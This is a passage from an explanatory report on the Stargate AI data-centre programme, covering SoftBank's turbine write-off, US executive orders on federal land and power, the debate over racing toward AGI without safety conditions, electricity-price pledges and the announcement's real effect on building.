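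On 10 November SoftBank reported a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) on its orders of power equipment for American data centres. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) breaks this down into $2.85 billion of advance payments that SoftBank could not get back and $880 million for changing and settling contracts. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion through rebates over ten years, but only if it buys more equipment, and it did not count the rebates as an asset.

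The Wall Street Journal found that SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbines, far more than it could use. Goto said that the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things.

Whether that amounts to default depends on what happened between SoftBank and its suppliers. A buyer defaults when it fails to do what the contract requires, but one that gives up its deposit and pays a settlement has usually left the contract by agreement, as the accounts seem to describe. Musk may have heard about the negotiations and interpreted them in the worst way. SoftBank may also have missed payments before it settled, but nobody has published evidence of that.

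The accounts also do not suggest that SoftBank lacked the cash for turbines. By the end of September it had paid $9.48 billion towards the equipment, about as much as Musk had once said it could not raise for all of Stargate. It wrote off advances equal to 30% of that sum. SoftBank seems to have spent too freely, although a richer company might have kept the surplus turbines until it needed them.

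SoftBank's share price is weak evidence of who was right. The shares fell more than 10% in Tokyo on the day of Musk's post, but the fall may have come before the post, since 金融界 carried it only after trading had closed. The shares rose nearly 14% on the following Tuesday, hours before the company announced a quarterly loss of ¥1.1 trillion ($7 billion), as Kageyama reported in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (2026). The turbine charge equalled about half of that loss. On Wednesday the shares fell by as much as 11% before partly recovering.

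Musk was still a competitor when he made the accusation. His rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI that February, also borrows heavily to buy AI chips, so it needs many of the same lenders as the companies building Stargate sites. In November 2026, as share prices fell and lenders demanded higher returns, Goto said it was not the time to invest aggressively.

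## What the announcement did in the politics of AI scaling

Trump offered the partners help with permits, power and land, but no federal money. At the White House he promised emergency declarations, easy approval for power plants beside the data centres, and federal land to build on. Two days later he said the government was "not putting up anything", as Latin Times' *Trump Says He ‘Doesn’t Know’ If AI Companies Can Fund* reported. The help was still valuable, because the companies needed electricity and permission to build on federal land, as Callanan noted in *Will Musk shoot down “Stargate?”*

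Trump had signed the main emergency declaration the day before the Stargate announcement. The order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (GovInfo, 2025), directs federal agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, partly because of demand from "the next generation of technology". It covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat, but not wind or solar power.

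The only question reporters at the event asked about data centres was whether Trump would rescind an order Joe Biden had signed a week earlier to open federal land to them. "No, I wouldn't do that," Trump said. Six months later he rescinded it and replaced it with one that kept the offer of land but dropped Biden's main conditions. The Federal Register published the two orders as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) and *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

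| | Biden's order, 14 January 2025 | Trump's order, 23 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | At least three Defense and three Energy Department sites, if possible | Interior and Energy Department sites, and military bases |
| Electricity | Builders must obtain new clean power to match their use hour by hour | No clean power rule; gas and coal equipment can qualify for help |
| Cost | Builders pay everything, including a market rent | Possible federal loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives |
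| AI models | Builders agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating risks | No terms |
| Security | Builders follow standards for protecting their models | No terms for models |

Biden's conditions applied only on federal land, so they would not have affected Abilene, which is on private land.

Trump's order is hard to reconcile with his remark that the government was putting up nothing. It directs the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative for data centres that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a federal environmental review. The order also directs agencies to create new exemptions from such reviews and to speed up permits under the clean air and water laws.

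The Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centres that July. The largest project, the 10-gigawatt Ohio campus, is at another of the department's sites, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County that it is leasing to an affiliate of SoftBank's SB Energy. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the campus's gas power plants under a trade agreement with the United States, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Two governments therefore helped arrange the largest Stargate site, though the US government announced no money of its own for it.

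In November 2026 the Army offered private companies 25-year leases at nine bases. It will reject any proposal for a data centre without a power plant, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

Connections to the grid were harder to speed up. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity, to take charge of connecting large users and to make those users pay for all the grid upgrades they need. In June 2026 the commissioners unanimously declined to claim that authority, Latitude Media reported. Instead, they ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The operators had until 17 August to reply, the law firm Linklaters noted.

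### The case for building so much

At the White House, Trump presented Stargate mainly as a way to compete with China. He wanted to keep AI in the United States, and said the money "normally would have gone to China or other countries". He gave no evidence, and China was an unlikely destination for OpenAI's data centres, since American export rules already barred sending the most advanced AI chips there. OpenAI had made a more plausible version of the argument a week earlier in its *Economic Blueprint*, which estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects and warned that the money would go to China-backed projects if the United States did not attract it.

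The jobs argument was weak for the long term. A project in western Kentucky, for example, involves about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

Trump also asked Altman about medicine, and Altman predicted that AI would cure diseases "at an unprecedented rate". Ellison described blood tests that detect cancer early and personal cancer vaccines that robots could make in about 48 hours. Doctors would still have to test whether such a vaccine worked. Nobody explained how much compute any of this would take, or why it required $500 billion of data centres.

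The argument that best fits the size of the pledge was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Altman said the project would allow "AGI to get built here". Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal. He said artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would come next and solve problems "that mankind would never, ever have thought that we could solve". An enormous investment makes sense if AI scaling leads to such systems, but a much smaller one might be enough if it only leads to better medical software.

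### Speed without safety terms

Neither OpenAI's statement nor the remarks about Stargate in Trump's transcript included a safety condition. None of the four speakers mentioned a risk from AI, even when Son predicted superintelligence. The day before the announcement, Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which PBS described as an attempt to put guardrails on the technology's risks to national security and the economy. The order had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results.

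It would be unfair to read too much into the omission, since companies seldom discuss how they test AI models when they announce a building programme, and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test its models. But Biden's land order, still in force on the day of the announcement, made such cooperation a condition of building on federal land. Trump could have asked the same of Stargate in return for his help.

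Some people who worried about AI's dangers still wanted the United States to move fast. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that AI smarter than almost all humans might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. If the United States and its allies were the only ones with that many, he wrote, they could gain a commanding and lasting lead over China.

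Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, disagreed about the race. He wrote on X on 27 January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He said no lab knew how to make sure that AI would pursue the goals its makers intended, and a lab that wanted to be careful could still lose to others that cut corners. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian that month that a developer with a comfortable lead can be prudent but may pay less attention to safety if a rival is close.

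These views conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's argument for speed works best if speed produces a large lead and the leader then uses some of that lead to be careful. The Stargate partners promised to build quickly but did not say when they might slow down.

### Foxconn and promises that shrink

Trump had announced another large investment at the White House in July 2017. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, was to spend $10 billion on a display-screen factory in Wisconsin and employ 13,000 people. In April 2021, Foxconn and the state signed a new contract for $672 million and 1,454 jobs, which cut the planned investment by 93%. Microsoft has since built a data centre on part of the land.

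Stargate has not shrunk the way Foxconn's Wisconsin project did. By Epoch AI's estimate, the Abilene site alone cost about three times Foxconn's original pledge, and OpenAI has signed contracts for far more. OpenAI also had a use for the buildings from the start, while Foxconn kept changing its plans for what to make in its own.

Another complaint about such announcements is that they include investments already under way. Stargate is more vulnerable to this complaint, because the partners counted Abilene and OpenAI has since used the Stargate name so broadly that it could reach the target without building anything extra.

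### DeepSeek and the cost of AI

On 20 January 2025, the day before the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost only $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but it made a $500 billion programme look extravagant. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than the Stargate pledge.

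Nadella replied on X by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently may increase its total use. If AI became cheaper, customers would want more of it and data centres would still fill up. Amodei made the related argument that when a given level of ability becomes cheaper, companies usually spend the savings, and more, on training a better model.

Spending since then fits their predictions. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $230 billion on capital investment in 2024, by CNBC's count. That rose to about $410 billion in 2025 and was heading for $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. DeepSeek did not persuade the four companies to build less. They may still be building too much, since companies that fear falling behind can all make the same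 mistake.

### Electricity bills and the fear of a rescue

Taxpayers could end up paying if a large AI company fails, even if the government puts up no money at the start. On 5 November 2025 Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop" for the loans.

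David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five leading AI companies and that others would replace any that failed. Friar said her choice of word had "muddied the point", and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But on 27 October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would also have cost taxpayers money. Trump's July order had listed loan guarantees as a possible form of support.

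Sacks's argument holds if one company fails because of its own mistakes. It is less reassuring if demand for AI falls, because the companies borrow from many of the same lenders and could get into trouble at the same time. A government might then find it hard to keep his promise.

Household electricity bills are a more immediate concern. On 4 March 2026 Trump brought technology companies to the White House to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. They promised to generate or buy the electricity their data centres need, to pay for grid upgrades, and to pay for reserved power even if they did not use it. Trump said that the companies "need some PR help" and that communities had rejected some data centres because of electricity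 prices, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026).

The commitments are voluntary, and the proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains no penalty for a company that breaks them. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) report in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts doubted the commitments would protect households. A data centre with its own gas plant still competes with ordinary power companies for gas and turbines, which can raise prices for everyone. The pledge may do more about grid costs. In Ohio, SB Energy is to invest $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the local utility, which the Department of Energy says will cost the public nothing.

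The White House meant the pledge to reduce local opposition, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump, Tech Companies Sign Pledge to Reduce Cost of Power Generation*, but opposition grew. Cook cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from August 2026 in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up sharply in about four months. People under 30 were the most opposed. Protesters complained that the plans were secretive and could harm the environment and their health, so cheaper electricity alone might not win them over.

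### How much the announcement caused

The announcement probably had little effect on how much the industry built. Stargate's $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, is $125 billion a year, or about 30% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent in 2025 and 17% of what they were expected to spend in 2026. Those companies had their own reasons to invest, and Microsoft had set its $80 billion budget before the announcement. Stargate's figure also overlaps with theirs, because OpenAI rents some of its compute from Microsoft and Amazon.

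Even for OpenAI, the announcement's effect on construction is hard to find. Abilene was already under way, Stargate LLC built nothing, and the later sites came from separate deals with companies that OpenAI would have needed anyway. The most likely exception is the Ohio campus, because SoftBank obtained federal land for it after a year of close dealings with the administration. But Japan's trade agreement could also explain how SoftBank got the land.

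The effect on policy was probably larger, though still modest. The energy emergency and Biden's offer of land came before the announcement, and Trump would very likely have favoured data centres without it. The announcement gave him a prominent project to take credit for and a reason to keep removing obstacles. OpenAI gained a public promise of presidential help. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) described the timing as taking full advantage of a "political publicity frenzy".

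The announcement's clearest effect was that other leaders began to measure their own plans against Stargate, whether or not its backers had the money. When Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France in February 2025, he called it the French equivalent of what the United States had announced with Stargate.
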